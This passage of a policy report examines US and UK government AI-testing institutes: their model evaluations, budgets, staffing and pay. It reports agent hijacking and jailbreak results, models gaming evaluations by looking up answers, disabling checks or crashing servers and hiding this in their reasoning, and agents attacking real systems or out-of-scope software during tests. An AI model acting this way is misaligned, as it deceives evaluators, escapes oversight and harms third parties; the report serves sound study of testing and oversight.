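In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and to share research and access to models. Two joint pre-deployment evaluations followed that year, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, according to UK AISI's index of its posts. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But those reports were about named American models, whereas the center's later model reports have been about Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison.

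The best public example of the center finding something a developer had missed is its July 2025 security test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other tools on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the center's staff found two new security weaknesses. The staff first thought the product's other defenses made these weaknesses useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack and got past those defenses about half the time. OpenAI gave some of the credit to the team's mix of skills, because the attack required both conventional hacking and knowledge of how AI agents go wrong.

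OpenAI described this as a case in which quick feedback from government led to a fix. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it had fixed weaknesses that government testers found. UK AISI published a post that September about its security work with both companies. These statements are fairly good evidence, since a company rarely gains by announcing its own flaws, although both companies had an interest in praising a voluntary arrangement. The companies chose which cases to describe, so the statements don't show how often testers reported a weakness that a developer did not fix.

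### The 2025 comparison with DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

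In the center's security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

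Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That conclusion depends on which American model is used. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so a company that wants to download a model and run it on its own computers can't choose them. Its American option in this comparison was gpt-oss. The center later published scores for gpt-oss and DeepSeek's V3.1 in its December report on another Chinese model. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks listed, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where it scored 54.8% against 42.6%. It lost only on the two cyber benchmarks.

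The cost claim is open to a similar objection. The center reported that one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. Comparing V3.1 with a single well-chosen rival can show that one American model offers better value, but not that American models in general do. The choice also had political weight, since Axios quoted a Republican congressman who hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek on government devices.

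The center's next DeepSeek report, an evaluation of V4 Pro, answers part of this criticism (CAISI, 2026). It explains how the center chose the American model for the cost comparison. The center excluded models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The calculation covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Still, the center published a result that contradicted the message of its 2025 press release, which is some evidence that politics did not decide its numbers.

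### How far behind the Chinese models are

Between the two DeepSeek reports, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It was also heavily censored in Chinese. Its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

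To turn many benchmarks into one measure of the gap, the center borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

The center then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

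On this measure V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, a model about eight months older, although by DeepSeek's own figures it matched American models only two months old. The single score doesn't show the large differences between fields. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench, which the center built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. A company cannot train its model on the answers to a test it has never seen, which is a good reason for a government tester to write its own.

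The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the center finished on July 8 and published on July 17. These are some of its scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
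| PortBench (rewriting software) | Private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | Public | 21.4 | Not available | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in the center's test of V4 Pro. Training on public benchmarks may explain the difference, but the center's software setup and limits on computing could also have affected it. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising such limits changes the measured ability of AI agents.

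The center tested GLM-5.2 for cyber ability, agent hijacking and safeguards, areas in which its developer, Z.ai, had published no benchmark results. None of 31 published hijacking attacks worked on the model, although the center's automated attacks, which adapt to each model, had more success. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests but none of ten longer tasks that required it to build a working attack. Testing only the first set would have made the safeguards look much stronger than they were. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though the center scored how much relevant detail the answers contained, not whether they were correct.

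The center tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a customer who downloaded it might, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This reflects how people would use each model, but it means the comparison partly measures the difference between open and closed models. The center noted that anyone running an open-weight model can get around its safeguards anyway.

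The center put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier in overall ability and about four months behind in cyber ability. UK AISI looked only at cyber ability and found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The agreement makes a serious mistake by either institute less likely, but the two often share methods, so their findings aren't fully independent.

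UK AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on July 23, a few days before the company planned to let anyone download it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so differences of a few points between reports shouldn't be given much weight. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which was useful for defenders to know before the model was released and could no longer be recalled.

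### Models that cheat on government tests

The center has also searched its old test transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to look for cases where a model solved a task in a way that defeated the purpose of the test. They sorted these into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring.

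On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models looked up answers online in at least 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by using newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs and by switching off checks in at least 0.2%. The center's internal version of CVE-Bench asks a model to exploit a known software flaw, and in at least 4.8% of those logs, a model earned a success by simply crashing the server.

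These figures are lower bounds, because the search tool may have missed cases. The cheating probably doesn't overturn the center's main comparisons, since GPT-5 had led V3.1 by about 29 percentage points on CVE-Bench, for example. But even a little cheating can mislead a tester about a particular skill, because crashing a server takes much less expertise than breaking into one. NIST also noted that cheating makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

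In July 2026, UK AISI found that all the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested for cheating tried to cheat on its hacking puzzles, CyberScoop reports. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. This figure includes failed attempts, whereas Hamin and Edelman counted only successes, so the two studies do not show that cheating increased from one year to the next.

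METR had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. UK AISI added that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that their reasoning text often did not mention it. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct can therefore miss it.

### What ten attempts at a cyber range can show

UK AISI's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has no active defenders, and its designers built in a path for the attacker to find. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version of the model saved later in training finished it in 6 of 10.

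These numbers are less precise than they look. If a model has the same chance p of finishing on each attempt, the chance of exactly k successes in 10 is

P(k) = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. A 95% interval leaves out the values of p that would make the observed result very surprising. At p = 6.7%, a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. At p = 65%, it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. So 3 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. The same calculation gives these ranges for other results:

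| Model and range | Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Later Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The later checkpoint may well be better than the earlier one, but the number of completions alone isn't enough to show it. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, a clearer difference than 1 success against 6 or 7. For some purposes the exact success rate hardly matters, because three successes prove that the model can complete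 the task and an attacker can try again after a failure.

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no planted path through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1 it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

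The institute listed many reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but it told British organizations to reassess their risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the centre's advice, which includes fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A company that tested its own model could publish the same result, but it would have less standing to tell the country's other companies to change their defenses.

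### Agents that attacked outside the test

Government testing can also cause harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on July 28, 2026, using several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted without permission against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions in all.

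Ten of 122 is about 8%, but that figure doesn't measure how often either model misbehaves, because it combines several models and all the runs used one challenge. The incident also shows that an outside tester can fail to contain a model, just as OpenAI failed to contain its own agents that month. UK AISI disclosed the incident in August. In October it described the security changes it had made and published a separate investigation of why Mythos 5 carried out the attack.

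UK AISI then tested for this kind of behavior in a simulation that could not reach real systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave it security tasks and watched whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack, which compromises software that other people depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests.

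Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state clearly that only listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI's own launch test of whether models stay within their permitted target had given the opposite result, with no failures for Astra and many for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, because the two tests put the models in different situations. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was much better at staying within bounds, when it was much worse in UK AISI's simulation. This is the strongest case in the public record for a second tester that designs its own tests.

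OpenAI had already qualified its results in a September 9 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. UK AISI's result is also limited, because the institute had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. The institute also drew on earlier incidents to design the test, and said that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains unsolved.

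The institute published the result on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so early customers did not have it when deciding whether to use Astra. Around the same time, OpenAI canceled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own tests had found problems with scope and authorization. Developers can therefore find this weakness themselves. No public evidence shows that the British test influenced OpenAI's decision.

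### Credit in the companies' system cards

When a developer releases a model, it describes the model's tests and known risks in a system card. In July 2026 Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the center. This claim covers only two cards, both older than GPT-6 Astra's, and it reflects only public credit, since companies choose which findings to publish and whom to credit.

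Limited capacity is one possible explanation. UK AISI has more staff and money than the center, which has lost people. In 2025 the center's testers were able to find serious weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a leading company's product, but that was before several of the disruptions of 2026.

The center may also have reported its findings privately. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said that the agreements support testing in classified environments, and that specialists from other agencies take part and give feedback through a joint task force. A developer could not publish classified findings. The timing of the GPT-5.6 card may also matter. OpenAI was preparing to release the model in June, when, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told the center to stop publishing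 its assessments. A company might have thought it unwise to publish the findings on the center's behalf.

Another possibility is that the two institutes look for different things. Much of the center's published work measures what models can do, and a system card would not credit anyone with finding a vulnerability because a model scored high on a hacking test. UK AISI puts more of its public effort into breaking safeguards. In February 2026 it published an automated method for creating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems, and in July it described its attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally. The two cards are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

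### The tests that nobody outside can see

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of leading models that were still unreleased. It had published five model reports, including the two joint ones from 2024, which would cover only a small part of those evaluations. UK AISI, by contrast, published about 40 posts between January and October 2026. Many were about partnerships, grants or software tools, but they also included evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra that identified each model by name.

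The center published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the June instruction. But by November, the newest item in the news section of its page was still the one on GLM-5.2, and the Associated Press reported, in the story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing research. Some results can still reach the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

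The center's published record on Chinese open-weight models is detailed enough for outsiders to judge its testing. The center has corrected developers' claims and explained its methods fully enough for other experts to dispute them. Those experts can also download the same models and repeat the public tests. For American models, the best evidence that government testing adds something comes from Britain and from the companies' own statements.

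The center clearly tests the leading American models. Its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off, which the public could not have produced. But those scores appear only for comparison. Outsiders cannot tell how many serious weaknesses the unpublished evaluations found, how many of those the developers fixed, or whether the center missed dangers that later became obvious. The public still does not know whether the center's test results supported the decision to block Mythos and Fable.

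## Staff, pay, money and computing compared with the developers

The center's small budget may be one reason it has published much less than UK AISI about American models. Congress gives it about $10 million a year. On the assumptions in IFP's cost model, that would pay for roughly 22 people and $700,000 of computing. A large developer can assign several times that many people to a problem within weeks. More money would help the center, but some obstacles to hiring experts would remain.

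### How much money the center has

For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026, Congress provided "up to" $10 million for the center and "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ. In an April letter to appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies counted the $10 million as part of the $55 million. The other $45 million pays for AI research elsewhere in NIST, but people sometimes mistakenly include it in the center's budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the center had also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years.

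IFP puts the budget at about $15 million because it includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The loan was $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. It predates the center's 2025 mandate and had a narrower purpose, mainly to develop ways of evaluating AI models and help federal agencies adopt them safely. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in 2025 for "IT modernization," which is probably part of the loan.

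A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. This one covered two years, which have ended, and the center may have to repay much of it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that GSA began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment in February 2024, and began favoring full repayment in May 2025. If the first rule applies to the center, it owes at least $5 million, which is half of one year's appropriation. The House and Senate proposals for 2027 would both give the fund only $5 million in new money for the whole government, so a second loan of the same size looks unlikely.

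### What Congress may provide for 2027

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027. According to NIST, that is an existing base of $11 million plus a $16 million increase. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), instead describes the $11 million base as part of the increase.

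With the increase, NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the target for 2027 is four. To meet even the lower target, the center would have to start publishing its evaluations again, which depends on officials' permission as well as money. The same request would cut NIST's research in fields close to the center's work, including $20.4 million from biotechnology and $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy.

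Members of Congress have discussed larger sums. H.R. 9363, Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, would provide $20 million a year, less than the White House requested. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. FedScoop reported that Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said the center would need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed it could use more resources but did not endorse a figure.

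The bill would authorize, or permit, $20 million in spending, but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. If Congress appropriated only $10 million, the center would have $10 million to spend.

In early December 2026, Congress had still not passed the appropriation for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. A stopgap law kept spending mostly at 2026 levels through December 11. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) by the law firm Akin. The White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap through March 31 and asked for exceptions to let some programs spend more in the meantime, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The exceptions Akin names are mostly for defense and space.

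Another stopgap spending bill would probably keep the center's funding near $10 million for half the fiscal year. Even if Congress then approved the full $27 million, the center would have six months left to hire people and buy equipment. Congress could also approve a different amount after the delay, because Democrats will control both chambers from January.

The spending bills give only a rough idea of the center's future funding. In June, NIST reported that the House bill would provide $725.4 million for its research account, close to the $729.2 million the White House requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say this is about $119 million below the 2026 level. The total does not determine the center's share. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists AI among the research fields its own bill supports.

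The administration could also give the center more money without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests moving some from NIST's research account, about 70% of which it considers flexible. That is consistent with NIST's figures, since local projects chosen by members of Congress took up about a third of the account in 2026. But the flexible part also pays for more than 2,000 staff in NIST's laboratories, so an extra $16 million for the center, though only about 2% of that part, would have to come from another laboratory.

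### How many people work there

The center does not publish a headcount. The best official figure is for AI work across all of NIST, which accounted for 93 permanent positions in fiscal 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time employees. The center has only some of them. If its share of the staff matched its share of the AI money, it would have about 15 full-time employees. IFP's cost model gives a staff of 22 for $10 million and 33 for $15 million. A permanent staff of 15 to 35 is therefore a reasonable guess, but contractors and people on loan from other organizations could raise the number, and recent departures could lower it.

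Losing a few people matters for a staff that small. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a Reuters report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If the center has 30 people, those three are a tenth of its staff, and they probably include some of the people who know most about dealing with developers.

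The center does not seem to be replacing the people it has lost. In November 2026, its careers page, last updated on September 30, listed all six teams as not hiring. NIST gave no reason. One small exception was the Applied Systems team's part in a research fellowship program run through the National Academies, which takes applications in February and August.

UK AISI had no technical vacancies that month either, so a lack of openings does not prove that an organization is in trouble. But UK AISI already had a much larger team. The center had asked for 34 more positions and did not know whether Congress would fund them, which may explain why it was not advertising.

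### The British institute's budget and pay

UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That target is not very useful, because testing a model costs about as much in a large country as in a small one.

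The difference in computing is probably larger than the difference in money. UK AISI has priority access to public computing programs worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers also use these machines, so their value does not count toward the institute's annual budget. But priority access lets a team run a large experiment without paying the whole cost from its own budget.

UK AISI also pays specialists more within the civil service by giving technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary, which they can spend as they like. AISI's *Careers* page also lists a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas the center hires only US citizens. Many AI researchers working in the United States are not citizens, so the center's rule excludes many qualified people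 no matter what it pays.

### What $10 million buys

IFP estimated the center's costs from the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it. It also consulted people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its estimates with UK AISI's staffing. IFP estimated that a "limited" center costing $26 million a year could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, while an "equipped" one costing $84 million a year could carry out all its tasks.

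The largest part of the $84 million, $24.6 million, would go to developing evaluations and standards. Monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations would take $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing results, working on international standards and coordinating with industry, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The rest would pay for leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

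The model assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and the support each person needs. It adds 10% for other overhead. It then adds 10% of that new total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. The cost of a center with n employees is therefore

cost = n × $350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = n × $454,300

Dividing $10 million by $454,300 gives about 22 employees. The computing budget is 22 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 0.08, or just under $680,000. The same calculation gives these results for the other budgets:

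| Annual budget | Employees | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $26 million (IFP's limited version) | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $27 million (2027 request) | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped version) | 185 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million (Obernolte's amendment) | 220 | $6.8 million |

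IFP is not neutral, since it signed the April letter asking Congress for more money. But its model predicts about 35 employees for an extra $16 million, close to the 34 positions NIST requested in its own plan.

The two differ much more on salaries. IFP assumes $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. NIST budgeted $143,913 each for 21 of the new positions, $169,279 each for ten senior ones and $77,771 each for three support staff, an average of about $145,500. At that average, and with IFP's other ratios unchanged, $10 million would pay for about 29 people instead of 22. But the lower salaries would also make the jobs harder to fill, so the center might not reach 29.

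NIST would also spend a larger share on outside help. Research contracts and services from outside government account for about $5.1 million of the $16 million increase, or almost a third, while contracts and grants make up about 8% of the total in IFP's model. Contracts can bring in rare skills quickly, but the center would still need staff who could judge the contractors' work. Salaries and benefits make up less than a third of NIST's proposed increase, partly because NIST expects to take time to fill the jobs, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year rather than 34.

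IFP also assumes that most evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, which would let the center build its tests first and later move the engineers to other work. This looks optimistic, because two models have already solved UK AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, which took five months to build. If tests become outdated this fast, the center will have to keep building new ones, and the $84 million estimate may be too low.

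IFP may have been too pessimistic in thinking that even a limited center would be unable to work AI incident response into industry standards. The center had less money than IFP's limited center in October 2026, when it helped write the guidance on AI incidents. That guidance is not a full industry standard, and two security agencies helped write it. Their help suggests that a small center can do more when other agencies lend it their experts.

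### How far the computing budget goes

The computing estimate is the weakest part of the model, because 8% is a guess about work that changes quickly. Some important tests are cheap enough for the center to afford easily. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so a dozen such runs would cost about $2,000.

Searching for rare behavior costs much more. A tester needs 2,995 runs to look for something that happens once in 1,000 runs. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $503,000, or three-quarters of the computing budget in a $10 million center, and they would cover one model on one kind of task. Simpler tasks would be cheaper, but a tester who used them might miss behavior that appears only in long tasks.

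Testing models on hard research problems can also be expensive. The research group Epoch AI organized attempts by GPT-6 Astra at a set of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The attempts took more than $220,000 of computing, equal to about a third of the center's annual computing budget. The center's mandate does not include mathematics, but testing whether a model can do original weapons research or automate AI development could cost just as much.

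Developers can reduce the cost by letting testers use their models for free, as OpenAI did for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. But accepting free computing makes testers more dependent on the developer, which could offer enough for a quick test but not a thorough one. The center has to obtain its own computing to test open-weight Chinese models.

### What to compare with a developer

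Total revenue and capital spending are poor measures of how well a developer can test its models. Revenue has to pay for training new models, running them for customers, and selling them. Capital spending buys data centers and chips that the company will use for years. A developer could double both without hiring another tester. The center does not train or sell frontier models, so even full funding from Congress would be only a tiny fraction of a developer's budget.

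A fairer comparison would count the people who design and run a developer's safety tests, their pay, and the computing they use. Developers do not publish these figures in a common form. Counting staff by job title is also difficult, because an engineer who builds tests for dangerous abilities may also build tests that help sell the product. The same computers can run both kinds of test.

In August 2026, Anthropic responded to that year's security problems by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is nearly seven times the staff the center would have for $10 million under IFP's model. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, 150 people would cost $52.5 million a year, and a developer's engineers probably cost more.

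The comparison is not exact, because many of those engineers were presumably protecting Anthropic's own systems and its customers' data, not testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. But Anthropic already employed them, and it did not need an appropriation, a public job announcement or a security clearance for each person before they could start.

The center does not need to match a developer's headcount to be useful, as its work on ChatGPT Agent showed. A small team can choose a few claims and check them well. But developers release new models every few weeks, and a staff of about 22 divided among six teams would average fewer than four people per team. It could not examine every model in cybersecurity, biology and agent behavior while also writing guidelines and testing Chinese systems.

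### Federal pay and temporary jobs

Most federal office workers are paid under the General Schedule, whose highest grade, GS-15, had a top salary of $195,200 in Washington in 2025. NIST uses its own pay bands, but the salaries in its request stay below that level. Kratsios told the House committee that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. A researcher who turned down $500,000 a year from a developer for the top GS-15 salary would give up more than $300,000 annually, not counting any company shares.

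IFP expects the center to need higher pay for senior researchers and team leaders, and points to two legal routes. One is to use special federal positions for senior scientists and other senior specialists, which have higher pay limits than GS-15. The other is the excepted service, which lets agencies hire outside the ordinary competitive process. Both routes still limit pay, and neither would match the best private offers. A larger appropriation would fund more of these jobs but would not change the legal limits on each person's pay.

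Another option is fixed-term jobs. Kratsios wants the center to recruit talented people for limited "tours of duty." Some people might accept lower pay for two years but not for ten. The center could also borrow staff from other agencies, or from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. That law doesn't cover loans from ordinary companies, so the center couldn't use it to borrow a developer's current employees. IFP considers such loans useful stopgaps but not enough even for the limited version of the center.

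Short tours also mean people leave soon after learning the work. The center then has to train replacements and loses the departing testers' knowledge of how earlier models behaved. A tester who expects to work for a developer afterward may hesitate to criticize it.

Private money could help too. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress that IFP favors, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including large fellowship programs. But if frontier developers became major donors, they would help fund the office that tests them, so the foundation would need strict rules on who could fund what.

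### What more money would not fix

More money could solve the computing shortage fairly quickly, since the center could rent what it needed. It would also let the center fill jobs that already have willing and qualified applicants, but several other obstacles would remain.

Obstacles to hiring include the citizenship rule and the security clearance that a person needs before working on classified tests. Clearances can be slow even when an agency has permission to hire. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had waived hiring limits to rebuild its workforce, but about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearances in September 2026. That is several times the center's likely staff. The center can reduce the delay by using uncleared people for most of its tests,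 because many tests do not involve secrets.

Conflict-of-interest rules can limit what people with the most relevant experience may work on. Federal law generally bars employees from official work that would affect their own financial interests. A former Anthropic researcher who still held the company's shares would have to sell them, get a waiver or avoid work that could affect their value. Shares that are not publicly traded can be difficult to sell. Ethics rules can also bar new employees for a year from matters involving a recent employer, unless the agency makes an exception.

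These rules protect the center's credibility, and removing them would be a mistake, but they are harder for a small office to follow. If only two people on the Cyber team can run a certain test and one of them recently left OpenAI, the team may have only one person to test OpenAI's next model. Money for a larger staff would help somewhat by making such conflicts easier to manage, but it would not reduce the time each case takes or help when an applicant refuses to sell shares.

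Applicants also have to believe that the job will last and that they can do good work. The center has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months in the job. His predecessor lost the job within days, apparently over his past employment, which may discourage others who have worked for developers. CISA faces a similar problem. Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned that it would struggle to bring people back after officials publicly criticized the agency and pushed staff out.

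AISI also lists opportunities to publish among the benefits of working there, which the center's staff have mostly lost. This could matter as much as salary to a researcher whose next job depends on published work. Officials could restore the opportunity to publish without asking Congress for money.

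## How nuclear, drug and bank regulators built their own expertise

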